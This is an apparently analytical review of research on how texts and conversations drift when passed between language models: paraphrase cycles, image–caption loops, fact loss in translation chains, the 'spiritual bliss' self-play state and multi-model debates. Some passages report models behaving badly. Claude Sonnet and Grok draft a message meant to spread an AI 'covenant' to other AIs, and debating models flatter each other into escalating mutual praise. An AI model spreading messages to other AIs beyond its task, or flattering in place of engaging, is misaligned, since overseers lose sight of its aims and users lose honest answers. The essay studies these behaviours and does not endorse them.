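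Heat maps of the distance between every pair of versions are better evidence that the text goes back and forth than a high score, because a chain that stopped changing altogether would score 1. The maps show that odd-numbered versions resemble one another, and so do even-numbered ones. The paper's example is a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. GPT-4o-mini's seventh version has a "safeguard" that keeps a majority from "dominating" the minority. The eighth uses "protection" and "overpowering" instead, and the ninth goes back to "safeguard" and "dominating".

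For the mixed chain, Wang and colleagues alternated among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and gave them whole paragraphs to paraphrase. The two-step pattern persisted. It also persisted when they varied the wording of the prompt.

We would have learned little from this result if only two models had taken turns, because versions two steps apart would come from the same model, which could simply be returning to its own usual wording. With four models in a fixed rotation, versions two steps apart always come from different models, so a model has to return to wording that a different model wrote. The paper does not say whether the models rotated or were picked at random. If they were picked at random with equal odds, a quarter of the comparisons are between two texts by the same model, and three eighths are between texts from the same developer, because OpenAI made two of the four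 models.

The main text gives no periodicity score for the mixed chain, so it is unclear whether mixing weakened the cycle. Wang and colleagues describe the cycle as intact, but they also call it strong when a more elaborate prompt lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. So the mixed chain's score could also have dropped substantially.

### A shared optimum or a reversible task?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the attractor is a statistical optimum that several models move toward. If they are right, the models' wording has a shared component that mixing can't remove. Their evidence is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text. They used Llama3-8B to calculate the perplexity of other models' paraphrases, each given the version just before it, and found that it fell as the chains went on.

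But this fall in perplexity has a simpler explanation. According to the paper, the models mostly replace words with synonyms after the first paraphrase. Each version then repeats most of the previous one, and almost any language model can predict it well given the previous version. Perplexity would fall even if the models did not tend towards the same wording. A better test of a shared optimum would be to calculate the perplexity of each paraphrase without giving Llama3-8B the previous version.

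The task itself may also cause the cycle, because paraphrasing is reversible. A model that replaces "start" with "begin" is likely to replace "begin" with "start" at the next step. Wang and colleagues make this point and tested four other reversible tasks. Paraphrasing scored 0.80, compared with 0.86 for polishing a text, 0.83 for making it clearer, 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style, and 0.87 for translating back and forth between English and Chinese. The style and translation tests are less informative because their instructions alternate between two opposite tasks.

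The best evidence for the task explanation comes from a small change to the experiment. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required a paraphrase that differed from both it and the current one, the cycle took three steps instead of two. The length of the cycle therefore depended on how many versions the model had to avoid.

Still, reversibility alone cannot explain why the same words return. A paragraph can be paraphrased in an enormous number of ways, so choosing freely among them would rarely produce the same version twice. The models must tend to produce only a few of these versions, and for the cycle to survive in a mixed chain, some of them must be common to the different models. Ordinary English usage may be enough to explain this overlap, since "begin" is an obvious substitute for "start". Most plausibly, the task causes the alternation between wordings,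 and a shared tendency to use common synonyms keeps it going when the models change.

Other results are evidence against a single optimum for all models. Geng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B settled into different wordings of the same sentence about a prologue. Models can therefore share some preferences and still have different attractors. To see how far their preferences overlap, researchers could run each of the four models alone on the same paragraphs and compare the final wordings with one another and with those of the mixed chain.

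At each step, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one, which probably strengthened the cycle. When they passed on less probable candidates instead, periodicity fell. A writer who asks several chatbots in turn for a paraphrase usually gets only one answer from each, so the cycle may be weaker in ordinary use.

Perez and colleagues found that their "continue" instruction produced the strongest attractors in tone. That instruction is not reversible, because a model cannot recover a text by continuing its continuation, so reversibility does not explain these attractors. A two-step cycle in wording is therefore weak evidence about whether mixing models would stop a text from becoming more polite or more cheerful.

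### Exact repetition with a newer model

In 2026, Geng and colleagues ran 50-step chains that alternated GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, with a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The starting texts were the opening sentences of documents in BookSum, a dataset for summarising long narratives. Some sentences still recurred word for word.

The paper plots the number of different sentences in the mixed chains but does not state an average. GPT-4o-mini alone produced about 24 different sentences in 50 steps on the same dataset, so around half of its outputs were repeats. Alternating between prompts instead of models increased the number of different sentences, although some repetition remained. The researchers describe the effect of alternating models as similar. Mixing models seems to add variety without ending repetition, but the size of the gain is unclear.

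A sentence can repeat in this chain because GPT-4o-mini returns to one it wrote earlier, or because DeepSeek-V4 Flash produces GPT-4o-mini's sentence without drawing on its own earlier outputs. Only repetition across models suggests a shared preference. A count of different sentences does not distinguish the two cases, but it would be easy to check which model wrote each copy.

Fifty steps may also be too few to find out where the wording settles. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini alone for 500 steps with random sampling. On BookSum, the average number of different sentences rose to about 106, and 66% of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps. Only 11% had narrowed to three or fewer sentences by then. The attractor is much looser than in Wang and colleagues' chains, partly because Geng and colleagues counted only exact repetitions.

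Few experiments mix models. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which also passes texts along chains of language models, deliberately avoids mixing them, keeping the process the same at every step so that differences between agents cannot explain the results.

### Loops of pictures and captions

An image generator and a captioning model can form a mixed chain by taking turns, one making a picture from a caption and the other captioning the picture. Neither model can run this loop alone, so researchers can't compare it with single-model chains. They can, however, replace one of the two models and see whether the loop ends with different pictures and captions.

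*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) linked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and the captioner LLaVA in a loop for its main experiment. An algorithm selected 100 starting descriptions to be as different in meaning as possible. Each was run at seven settings for the randomness of the captions, which made 700 loops of 100 rounds each. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Other common endpoints were stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and cities at night.

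The count of 12 motifs is approximate. An algorithm sorted the final descriptions into groups, and the researchers used a rule of thumb to decide when further groups stopped improving the fit. When they analysed each randomness setting separately, the same procedure gave between 14 and 20 groups. They interpret the lower number for the pooled data as a sign that the loops reached similar endpoints at all settings. This is plausible, but a real count of motifs should not fall with more data. It is safer to conclude that loops with very different starting points ended in a small number of recognisable scenes.

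To test other models, Hintze and colleagues paired each of four image generators with each of four captioners and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting descriptions for 100 rounds. All pairs again converged on groups of similar, generic images, though these groups differed slightly from pair to pair.

The researchers also measured how much the content changed from one round to the next. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in this measure, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%, possibly because the captioner determines which details of a picture carry over to the next round. But if the measure compares the captions, as the main analysis did, it may partly reflect differences in the captioners' vocabulary. It also captures only how fast the content changes, so two captioners could produce changes of the same size and still lead to different scenes.

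The 16 pairs are less varied than they seem, since two of the generators are versions of Stable Diffusion and three of the captioners are LLaVA models or, judging by the name, close relatives. The small effect of the generator could mean that generators matter little in such a loop, or that these four were too similar for the choice to make a difference.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also ran loops of pictures and captions, starting from text or from photographs of people showing emotions. From the second round on, the similarity between consecutive images was generally above 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical. Because the loop appeared to stabilise quickly, the large experiments used a single round.

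This kind of stability does not rule out further drift, because small steps can add up to a large change. In Hintze and colleagues' loops, consecutive descriptions differed by only about 0.13 to 0.22, depending on the randomness setting, yet the final descriptions differed from the starting ones by about 0.85. The two studies measure similarity on different material, so their figures are not directly comparable. High similarity between consecutive images also doesn't show that loops with different starting points end in the same place.

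The motifs that loops settle on may not be final. The science news site Scimex reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* that some of Hintze's loops ran for up to 1,000 rounds. The images became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later.

In the same article, Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the training data, since the models learned from millions of images of things that people like to photograph. This would explain why different pairs of models end up with similar scenes, but the experiment did not vary the training data. Lighthouses and cathedrals may instead recur because the generator can draw them and the captioner can describe them without losing much detail. Testing loops with models trained on very different image collections would help to separate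 these explanations.

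## Experiments on factual accuracy in mixed chains

A chain can also make a text less accurate. Biases in tone can point in opposite directions, so a model that makes texts gloomier can partly undo the effect of one that makes them more cheerful. Factual errors usually have no opposite. If one model changes a lorry into a bus, the next model receives only the text with the bus, so it has no basis for changing it back.

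*Lost Before Translation* reports both convergence in tone and loss of facts in 100-step chains run by Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash alone. The researchers instructed the model to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. To test tone, they wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4, so tentative texts became more assertive and overconfident ones less so. To test facts, they marked 26 details in an invented news article about library renovations. About nine survived on average, and asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader brought back almost none of the others.

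Geng and colleagues give a general inequality that explains why lost details rarely return. Let X and Y be the probability distributions of the current text in two chains that started from different articles, and let P contain the probabilities with which the next model turns each text into each other text. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart. If one chain starts with an article about a lorry and the other with an article about a bus, each rewrite leaves the two chains no easier to tell apart than before. The inequality holds for any model at any step, so it also applies to mixed chains. Once both articles have led to the same text, no later model can determine from that text which article it came from. A model can still restore a detail that it learned in training, such as the capital of a country,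 or one that follows from the rest of the text.

The inequality does not determine what a text becomes. A chain can lose facts while the story keeps changing, but fact loss and attraction can also occur together if models fill the gaps with whatever seems plausible.

### What mixing should do to facts

The simplest assumption is that each model loses a fixed share of the remaining facts at every step and never restores any. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for chains of different models. If the model at step i makes an error with probability V_i, independently of the others, and no later model repairs it, the probability of at least one error in d steps is

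1 − (1 − V_1)(1 − V_2) … (1 − V_d)

The probability that a single fact survives the chain is the product of its survival probabilities at each step. Suppose one model loses 1% of the facts per step and another loses 3%. After 100 steps, the first model alone keeps 37% of the facts and the second keeps 5%. An equal mix keeps 13%, well below the midpoint of 21%. The order of the models doesn't affect how many facts survive, whereas the last model can strongly influence tone.

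A mixed chain can keep fewer facts than either model would alone if the models lose different ones. Suppose two models, each used alone, keep nine of 26 details indefinitely. If both keep the same nine, a mixed chain keeps them too. If their selections are unrelated, they have only about three details in common (9 × 9 / 26), and a long mixed chain loses the rest. Similarity between models therefore limits the damage that mixing does to facts, but mixing cannot remove a bias in tone that the models share.

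### Translating the news 100 times

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues ran the main experiment on factual accuracy in mixed chains, presented in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (ACL 2025). They had language models translate 150 BBC news articles from 2024, each 100 to 200 words long, from English into French or Thai and back, 100 times. The prompt asked the models to preserve all of the original meaning. In the mixed chain, each translation went at random, with equal odds, to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, both small models from 2024 or earlier. They chose French and Thai because, of the six languages tested in single-model chains, French had caused the least distortion and Thai the most.

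The experiments measured accuracy with FActScore, which breaks a text into short claims and checks each against a trusted source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, so a text with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.75. Here the source was the original article, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took no part in the chains. FActScore does not penalise omissions, so a text that shrank to one correct sentence would score 1 despite losing most of its details.

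In one example, Llama, working alone, repeatedly translated a report into Thai and back. The original report was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By the 50th, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. By the 100th, the compensation went to a small car. None of these versions mentioned the lorry or gave the amount in pounds.

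The table gives the average change in FActScore per round trip, with its standard error:

| Chain | French | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | −0.004 ± 0.003 | −0.018 ± 0.009 |
| Mistral alone | −0.007 ± 0.004 | −0.038 ± 0.022 |
| Mixed | −0.007 ± 0.004 | −0.035 ± 0.019 |

Mohamed and colleagues describe the French mix as slightly worse than either model alone, but on this measure it did as well as Mistral. They report that the mix also did worse on five measures of similarity to the original texts, but they show those results only as curves. The Thai mix lost accuracy faster than Llama and slightly more slowly than Mistral.

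Both mixes were worse than the midpoint between the two models, which is −0.0055 for French and −0.028 for Thai. A mix would also fall below the midpoint if each model lost facts at its own fixed rate, so this result does not show that the models made each other worse. A mix would contradict the fixed-rate explanation only if it lost facts faster than Mistral, and the French figures are too close to tell whether it did.

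The averages are useful for ranking the chains, but they are not the actual change in score per round trip. The researchers report an average of −0.036 for a chain that ended at 0.04, but a fall from 1 to 0.04 over 100 round trips averages less than 0.01 per round trip. They do not explain the calculation, which probably gives extra weight to the early round trips, when accuracy falls fastest.

The stated errors are also large. The Thai mix and Llama alone differ by 0.017, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.021 if their errors are independent. The ranking of the single models is more reliable than these errors suggest, because Llama lost accuracy more slowly than Mistral in all 18 combinations of three datasets and six languages. Across these 36 results (18 per model), the standard error is always between half and four fifths of the average change, which suggests that the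 errors mostly reflect how unevenly accuracy falls along a chain rather than how much the articles differ. The ranking of the mixes has no comparable support, because the researchers tested the two-model mix on only one dataset and two languages.

### More languages and a third model

In a further experiment, each round passed through two or four other languages, in random order, before returning to English. One version added a third model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the resulting FActScores:

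| Models | Languages besides English | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Mistral | French, Thai | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| Llama, Mistral, Gemma | French, Thai | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| Llama, Mistral | French, Thai, Chinese, German | 0.054 | 0.04 |

After ten rounds, more than 90% of the claims in the texts no longer matched the original articles. All three chains ended at the same FActScore, but they may not have reached the same attractor, because FActScore only measures how far a text is from its original. Two stories that each match 4% of the original claims can have nothing else in common, and some claims may match only because the story and the original are both about, for example, a road accident.

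The chain with four other languages lost accuracy fastest per round, but each of its rounds took five translations, compared with three in the chains with two other languages. By the tenth round it had gone through 50 translations and the others 30, so the extra translations alone could explain its lower score.

Adding Gemma slowed the loss of facts a little. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this was because Gemma is larger, with nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to the others' seven and eight billion. They never ran Gemma alone on translation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having more models from that of having a better one. Gemma also reduced Mistral's share of the work from a half to a third. If each model loses facts at a fixed rate, any third model that loses fewer than the average of the first two will slow the loss, whether or not variety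 helps. A fairer test would add a third model about as accurate as the average of the other two.

### Why did rephrasing give a different result?

Mohamed and colleagues also had the models rephrase 30 of the news articles 100 times in English. Of the single models, Llama drifted from the original most slowly, followed by Mistral. The mix of those two declined faster, and adding Gemma this time produced the fastest decline. The order was the same for factual accuracy, although accuracy fell more steadily than in translation and had not clearly levelled off after 100 steps.

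Part of the disagreement may come from Gemma. When the researchers ranked the single models on rephrasing, Gemma came last. A model can be good at translating Thai and still change the meaning when it rephrases English. Accurate translation depends on knowing both languages, whereas rephrasing requires a model to change the wording even when the text is already clear. Gemma could therefore be the better model for translation and the worse one for rephrasing, in which case variety would explain neither result.

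Gemma cannot be the reason that Llama and Mistral together did worse than either alone. If each model lost facts at a fixed rate, their mix would score between them, so this result is the study's best evidence that mixing can compound factual errors. The two models may lose different facts. A single model may also eventually reach wordings that it can repeat without further damage. When Llama translated with almost no randomness, for instance, its accuracy fell only in the first two round trips. A second model that words things differently might keep changing such a text and put more facts at risk. Geng and colleagues found that alternating between models produces more distinct sentences, which fits this explanation, but they did not check facts. The evidence from rephrasing is also thin, since it comes from 30 articles and the researchers show the results only as curves.

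### Newer models, one at a time

Researchers have since run similar tests on larger and newer models, but each model worked alone. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate texts through a series of languages and back. On a quality scale where 80 usually counts as good enough for use, leading open models scored above 88 with widely used languages and below 50 with languages that have little training text. The gap between French and Thai is therefore unlikely to be limited to small models.

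Whether a chain loses facts depends on the model and the task. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models a work handover with 12 invented facts, such as names, deadlines and budgets, and told them to pass on the complete message six times. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five message formats. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, kept 61% to 82%.

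Zeng also tested whether later steps correct an error. After the third step of Qwen's chains, a program replaced one person's name with a wrong one, and the chains ran for three more steps. The wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, about as often as the correct name remained in chains without the change. The rest of the message contained no clue to the correct name, so no model could have restored it. There was no clear sign that the change made other facts less accurate. Errors that contradict the rest of a text may be easier to correct, but Zeng did not test any.

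Zeng did not test a mix of strong and weak models, but these results allow a rough prediction. When told to keep names and numbers word for word, Qwen kept 81.7% of the facts after six steps, a loss of about 3.3% per step, and DeepSeek kept all of them. If each model took three of the six steps, the chain should keep about 90%, because DeepSeek's steps would lose no facts but would not restore those Qwen had dropped.

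Even strong models seriously damage documents in harder tasks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on making complex edits to documents and then reversing them. One task was to split an accounting ledger into several files and then merge them again. After ten pairs of edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost 25% of the content on average. In longer runs with four OpenAI models, documents were still getting worse after 50 pairs, though more slowly. Most of the loss came from a few large errors.

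These chains do not lose content at a constant rate. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both kept about 91% of the content after the first pair of edits. At a constant rate, each would have kept about 40% after ten pairs, but GPT 5 kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 kept 64%. Some content is evidently easier to damage than the rest, so the effect of mixing models would depend on whether they damage the same content. Laban and colleagues did not mix models, so their results do not show whether this happens.

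Their results do suggest how much harm one weak model could cause. A single pair of edits by GPT-4o left 46% of the content intact, whereas ten pairs by Gemini 3.1 Pro left 81%. One turn by GPT-4o could do more damage than all of Gemini's turns in the same chain. The damage would also persist in chains like those of Mohamed and colleagues, in which each model receives only the latest version of the document. A model that also received the original could restore what an earlier one had lost.

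## Experiments on conversations between models from different developers

The formulas for chains are at best a rough guide to conversations between two models. Each model in a chain receives only the latest text, whereas both models in a conversation can read everything written so far. A model may therefore imitate its own earlier turns or its partner's. The two models can also keep different styles to the end, while a chain has a single text that settles into one style.

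Two copies of one model talk to each other in self-play, while two different models talk in mixed-play. Self-play serves the same purpose as a single-model chain because it shows how a model's output tends to develop without the influence of a different model.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known attractor in self-play comes from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the model's system card, which reports tests run before release. The researchers had two copies of the model talk with no assigned topic, in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies were soon discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or nearly empty messages. The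 word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

The 90 to 100% figure refers to talk about consciousness. The card gives no percentage for the later spiritual stage and says only that "most" conversations reached it. Claude Opus 4 also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, although these tests gave it a task or role. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this.

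When the researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically had not reached the spiritual stage. Reaching that stage therefore depends partly on making the models continue after they have nothing left to discuss.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the bliss state to games of Chinese whispers with AI-generated images, in which a slight bias grows with every copy. On this account, each copy of Claude replies a little more warmly than it was addressed. A conversation partner that replied less warmly should then stop the escalation, while one with the same tendency should continue it, whichever company made it.

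### Does bliss survive a different partner?

There seems to be no systematic test of Claude Opus 4 in conversation with another developer's model. Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) took the bliss state as its starting point but tested DeepSeek-V3 without a second model. Bricknell gave DeepSeek-V3 1,000 long conversations between people and chatbots, and after each one asked the model which part of it was "most alive". The answers fell into five clusters. The text of a conversation predicted the cluster moderately well, with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The history of a conversation therefore affects how the model describes itself, although one commenter pointed out that a differently worded question might have produced different clusters.

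*Models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, comes closer to a test. Its author ran 30-turn self-play conversations from five open-ended prompts and found that models from different developers settled into different patterns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned almost any subject into a system or a procedure. When the author told two copies to talk about climbing, they ended up repeating a line about how gyms grade their routes, much like the two-step cycles in paraphrase chains. When the author forbade frameworks and protocols, a branching decision scheme still appeared by turn 22.

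The author then paired Claude Sonnet with Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. The two invented a colour called "synchroil", which stood for mutual recognition between AIs, and wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it. They then performed a "rite of encoding" and drafted a message meant to spread the idea to other AIs. Claude eventually said they seemed to be stuck in a pattern. Grok agreed, in the same ceremonial language, and the conversation ended with the two exchanging a wave emoji between black squares.

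This looks a lot like the bliss state, so a partner from another company does not always prevent the escalation. But it is one conversation, with a different Claude model, and the author reports that Grok also drifts into strange language when it talks to itself. We therefore can't tell from this pairing what a partner less prone to such drift would do.

A reader of the post compressed the transcript files to compare how repetitive they were, since repetitive text shrinks more. Six files of mixed conversations shrank by a factor of 3 to 4, and nearly all the self-play files by a factor of 9 to 57. The mixed conversations may therefore be less repetitive, but the difference could also arise if the files contain different numbers of conversations.

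### Debates among seven models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) compared self-play and mixed-play under controlled conditions. The mixed debates used seven models from six developers: GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano from OpenAI, Claude 4.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Grok 4.1 from xAI, Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba and Nemotron 3 Nano from Nvidia. Most are small, cheap models. An eighth model, Claude 4.5 Opus, took part only in shorter self-play debates.

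Each debate covered one of 20 topics, such as free college, zoos or the death penalty. It opened with a neutral remark about the topic and lasted 20 turns. One model received arguments for a proposal and the other arguments against it, and each was told that it held its assigned view "intrinsically".

To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping turned every response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then subtracted the average embedding for the topic, so the remaining differences reflect how a model argues more than what it argues about. They call a model's last response its endpoint.

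In self-play, the debates began in the same region and moved apart, each model toward its own part of the space. The same thing happened when the models had no side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some debates three times. To measure how distinct these regions are, Ko and Geiping define the basin separation of model A as

S(A) = min d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own mean, d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, and the minimum is taken over all other models B. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is distinct. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

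However, the score is above 1 for almost any data. If D is the distance between the two models' mean endpoints, then

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²

so S(A) equals 1 plus [W(B) + D²] / W(A) for the nearest model B. Two models with exactly the same spread of endpoints around exactly the same mean would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

The appendix has better evidence. Its figures imply that D² is about 0.10 for Grok and Gemini Flash. With 20 topics, chance would produce a D² of about 0.02 if the two models had the same true mean, so their mean endpoints do seem to differ. But the means are only 0.32 apart, and Grok's endpoints typically lie 0.56 from their own mean, so the two regions overlap a good deal. Another test, which measured how well the endpoints group by model on a scale from −1 to 1, gave 0.066. This is weak grouping, but more than random relabelling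 would produce.

These regions are also looser than the attractors in chains, which are defined by convergence from different starting points. Only three models (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen) showed this convergence, with their spread across topics shrinking between the first turn and the last. The other five developed recognisable habits, but their spread across topics grew.

### How far two models move toward each other

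For a given topic, let s_A and s_B be the endpoints of two models in self-play, and m_A and m_B their endpoints when they debate each other. Ko and Geiping use four measures:

- Contraction is 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|. It is positive if the models end closer together than they do in self-play.
- Partnerward pull is α_A = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|². It measures how far A moves along the line from its own self-play endpoint (0) to its partner's (1).
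- The dominance of A over B is α_B − α_A. It is positive if B moves further toward A than A moves toward B.
- Off-axis drift is |(m_A − s_A) − α_A(s_B − s_A)| / |s_B − s_A|. It measures how far A moves sideways from that line.

For example, suppose s_A is at (0, 0), s_B is at (1, 0), and the debate ends with m_A at (0.3, 0.4) and m_B at (0.4, −0.2). A has a pull of 0.3 and an off-axis drift of 0.4. B has a pull of 0.6, so A dominates by 0.3. The models end only 0.1 apart along the line from s_A to s_B, but because they moved sideways in opposite directions, the full distance between them is still 0.61, a contraction of 39%.

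Average contraction in the real debates was 23.6%. The highest value, 68.0%, came from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, the only pair from a single developer. Pairs from different developers averaged about 21% but varied widely. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash reached 52.7%, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in self-play, at −1.3%.

The average covers 17 rows but only 16 pairs, because the table lists Grok and Qwen twice, in opposite orders. Counting that pair once changes the average for different developers only slightly, to 21.5%. The two rows are also a small check on the method, and their results are similar. The contractions are 9.0% and 11.7%, and Qwen dominates in both, by 0.23 and 0.26.

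For four pairs, the 95% interval for contraction includes zero, so these models may not have moved closer. Three of the four pairs involve Grok. When Ko and Geiping repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, Grok and Gemini Flash ended further apart than in self-play, with a contraction of −13.4% (interval −26.3% to −1.0%).

GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, so their debates can't show whether models from the same company converge more easily. GPT-4.1 nano might be easily influenced and have moved just as far toward any other partner.

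### Who pulls whom

The table lists each model's average pull and off-axis drift. The baseline is the drift Ko and Geiping would expect from ordinary variation among a model's self-play endpoints.

| Model | Partnerward pull | Off-axis drift | Baseline for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.950 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.679 |
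| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.650 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.667 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.748 |

Claude Haiku moved least and pulled its partners most. It dominated Nemotron by 0.54, GPT-4o mini by 0.51 and Gemini Flash by 0.48. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, with an interval that includes zero, although Ko and Geiping write that it dominated all its partners. Qwen dominated the other four models it debated.

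The pulls themselves are probably too high, because the formula gives a positive value even when the partner has no influence. Suppose A usually ends at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0), but A happened to end its one self-play debate on a topic at (0, 1). If A then ends the mixed debate at (0, 0), the formula gives a pull of 0.5, although A has only returned to its usual position. The pull would also be 0.5 if the self-play debate had ended at (0, −1).

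The size of this error depends on how much a model's endpoint varies between debates on the same topic. Ko and Geiping checked this only for some models, by comparing graphs. In the extreme case where all the variation in Nemotron's endpoints is random, the error alone would give it a pull of about 0.67 toward Gemini Flash. Gemini Flash's own endpoints vary little, so the error alone would give it a pull of at most about 0.25. Its average pull was 0.54, so its partners did influence it.

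This objection also doesn't undermine the finding that Claude Haiku dominates Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku's endpoints vary more than theirs, and if more of that variation is also random, the error makes Claude Haiku look easier to pull than it is. Its real lead would then be larger than the reported one.

Contraction does not have this problem, because random variation affects the distance between the models in both self-play and mixed-play. If anything, the variation hides part of the contraction. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, contraction rose from 23.6% to 44.0%. They consider the higher figure an overstatement, but it may still be the better estimate for a model's general style, since averaging removes random variation that no partner could reduce. The lower figure describes individual debates better. The direction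 of influence is less certain, because dominance changed sign in seven of the 17 rows with this averaging.

Off-axis drift averaged 0.817, but most of this is ordinary variation rather than evidence that mixed pairs end up in places neither model reaches alone. Ko and Geiping measured a baseline by replacing a model's endpoint in the mixed debate with its self-play endpoint from another topic, which gave an average drift of 0.752. The difference of 0.065 is statistically clear but small. It may be an underestimate, because debates on different topics probably differ more than debates on the same topic.

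### Habits that spread

Embeddings do not show what the models did differently, so Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each turn for traits such as flattery and agreement. They measured transfer from model A to model B as B's average score when it debated A minus B's average score in self-play.

Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. It raised the share of such commentary in its partners' turns by 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other model raised it by more than 0.04. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller relative of Gemini Flash, praised the observation and began to analyse the conversation too.

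Part of this transfer occurs because a model has to talk about the conversation to answer questions about it. To test whether the meta-commentary would persist without Claude Haiku's prompting, researchers could replace Claude Haiku halfway through a debate and see whether its partner kept commenting on the conversation.

Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite (0.12), Qwen (0.10) and GPT-4o mini (0.08). When Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, their mild compliments grew until they exchanged almost nothing but praise, in phrases that barely changed from turn to turn. The two models come from different developers, Google and OpenAI, but on average both flatter more than the other models in the study. Flattery is therefore largely a shared component of their biases, and combining the two models does not remove it.

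### Opinions

After every turn, each model rated its agreement with six statements about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5. Models without an assigned side settled at different levels, with Grok more supportive of the proposals and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. They did not become steadily more extreme.

In mixed debates, Gemini, the GPT models and Qwen tended to move toward neutral positions, whichever side they were assigned. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. A mixed debate can therefore end in compromise, reversal or continued disagreement, depending on which models take part.

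The ratings also show that Grok's responses sometimes became similar to its partner's in the embedding space while the two models still disagreed. Contraction in that space therefore does not establish that mixing models makes opinions more moderate. The ratings are limited too, because a model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it argues in the debate.

### Compromise on style, with a common drift

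The debates mostly ended in a partial compromise in style, often closer to the model with the stronger pull. Claude Haiku's debates with Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini came closest to one model dominating the other, but even there both models kept a good part of their own style. The embeddings show little sign of compounding, except for the small excess in off-axis drift and the divergence between Grok and Gemini Flash.

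The embedding measures can't show whether biases cancel, because they compare endpoints only with other endpoints. If every debate drifted toward politeness by the same amount, neither contraction nor pull would change. The measures therefore capture only the part of the models' habits that differs from model to model.

The trait scores do show a common drift. Average agreement rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive tone rose from 0.16 to 0.48, and rebuttals became rarer. Agreement rose in all six models for which the appendix gives figures. Social filler such as thanks grew to about half of GPT-4o mini's late turns.

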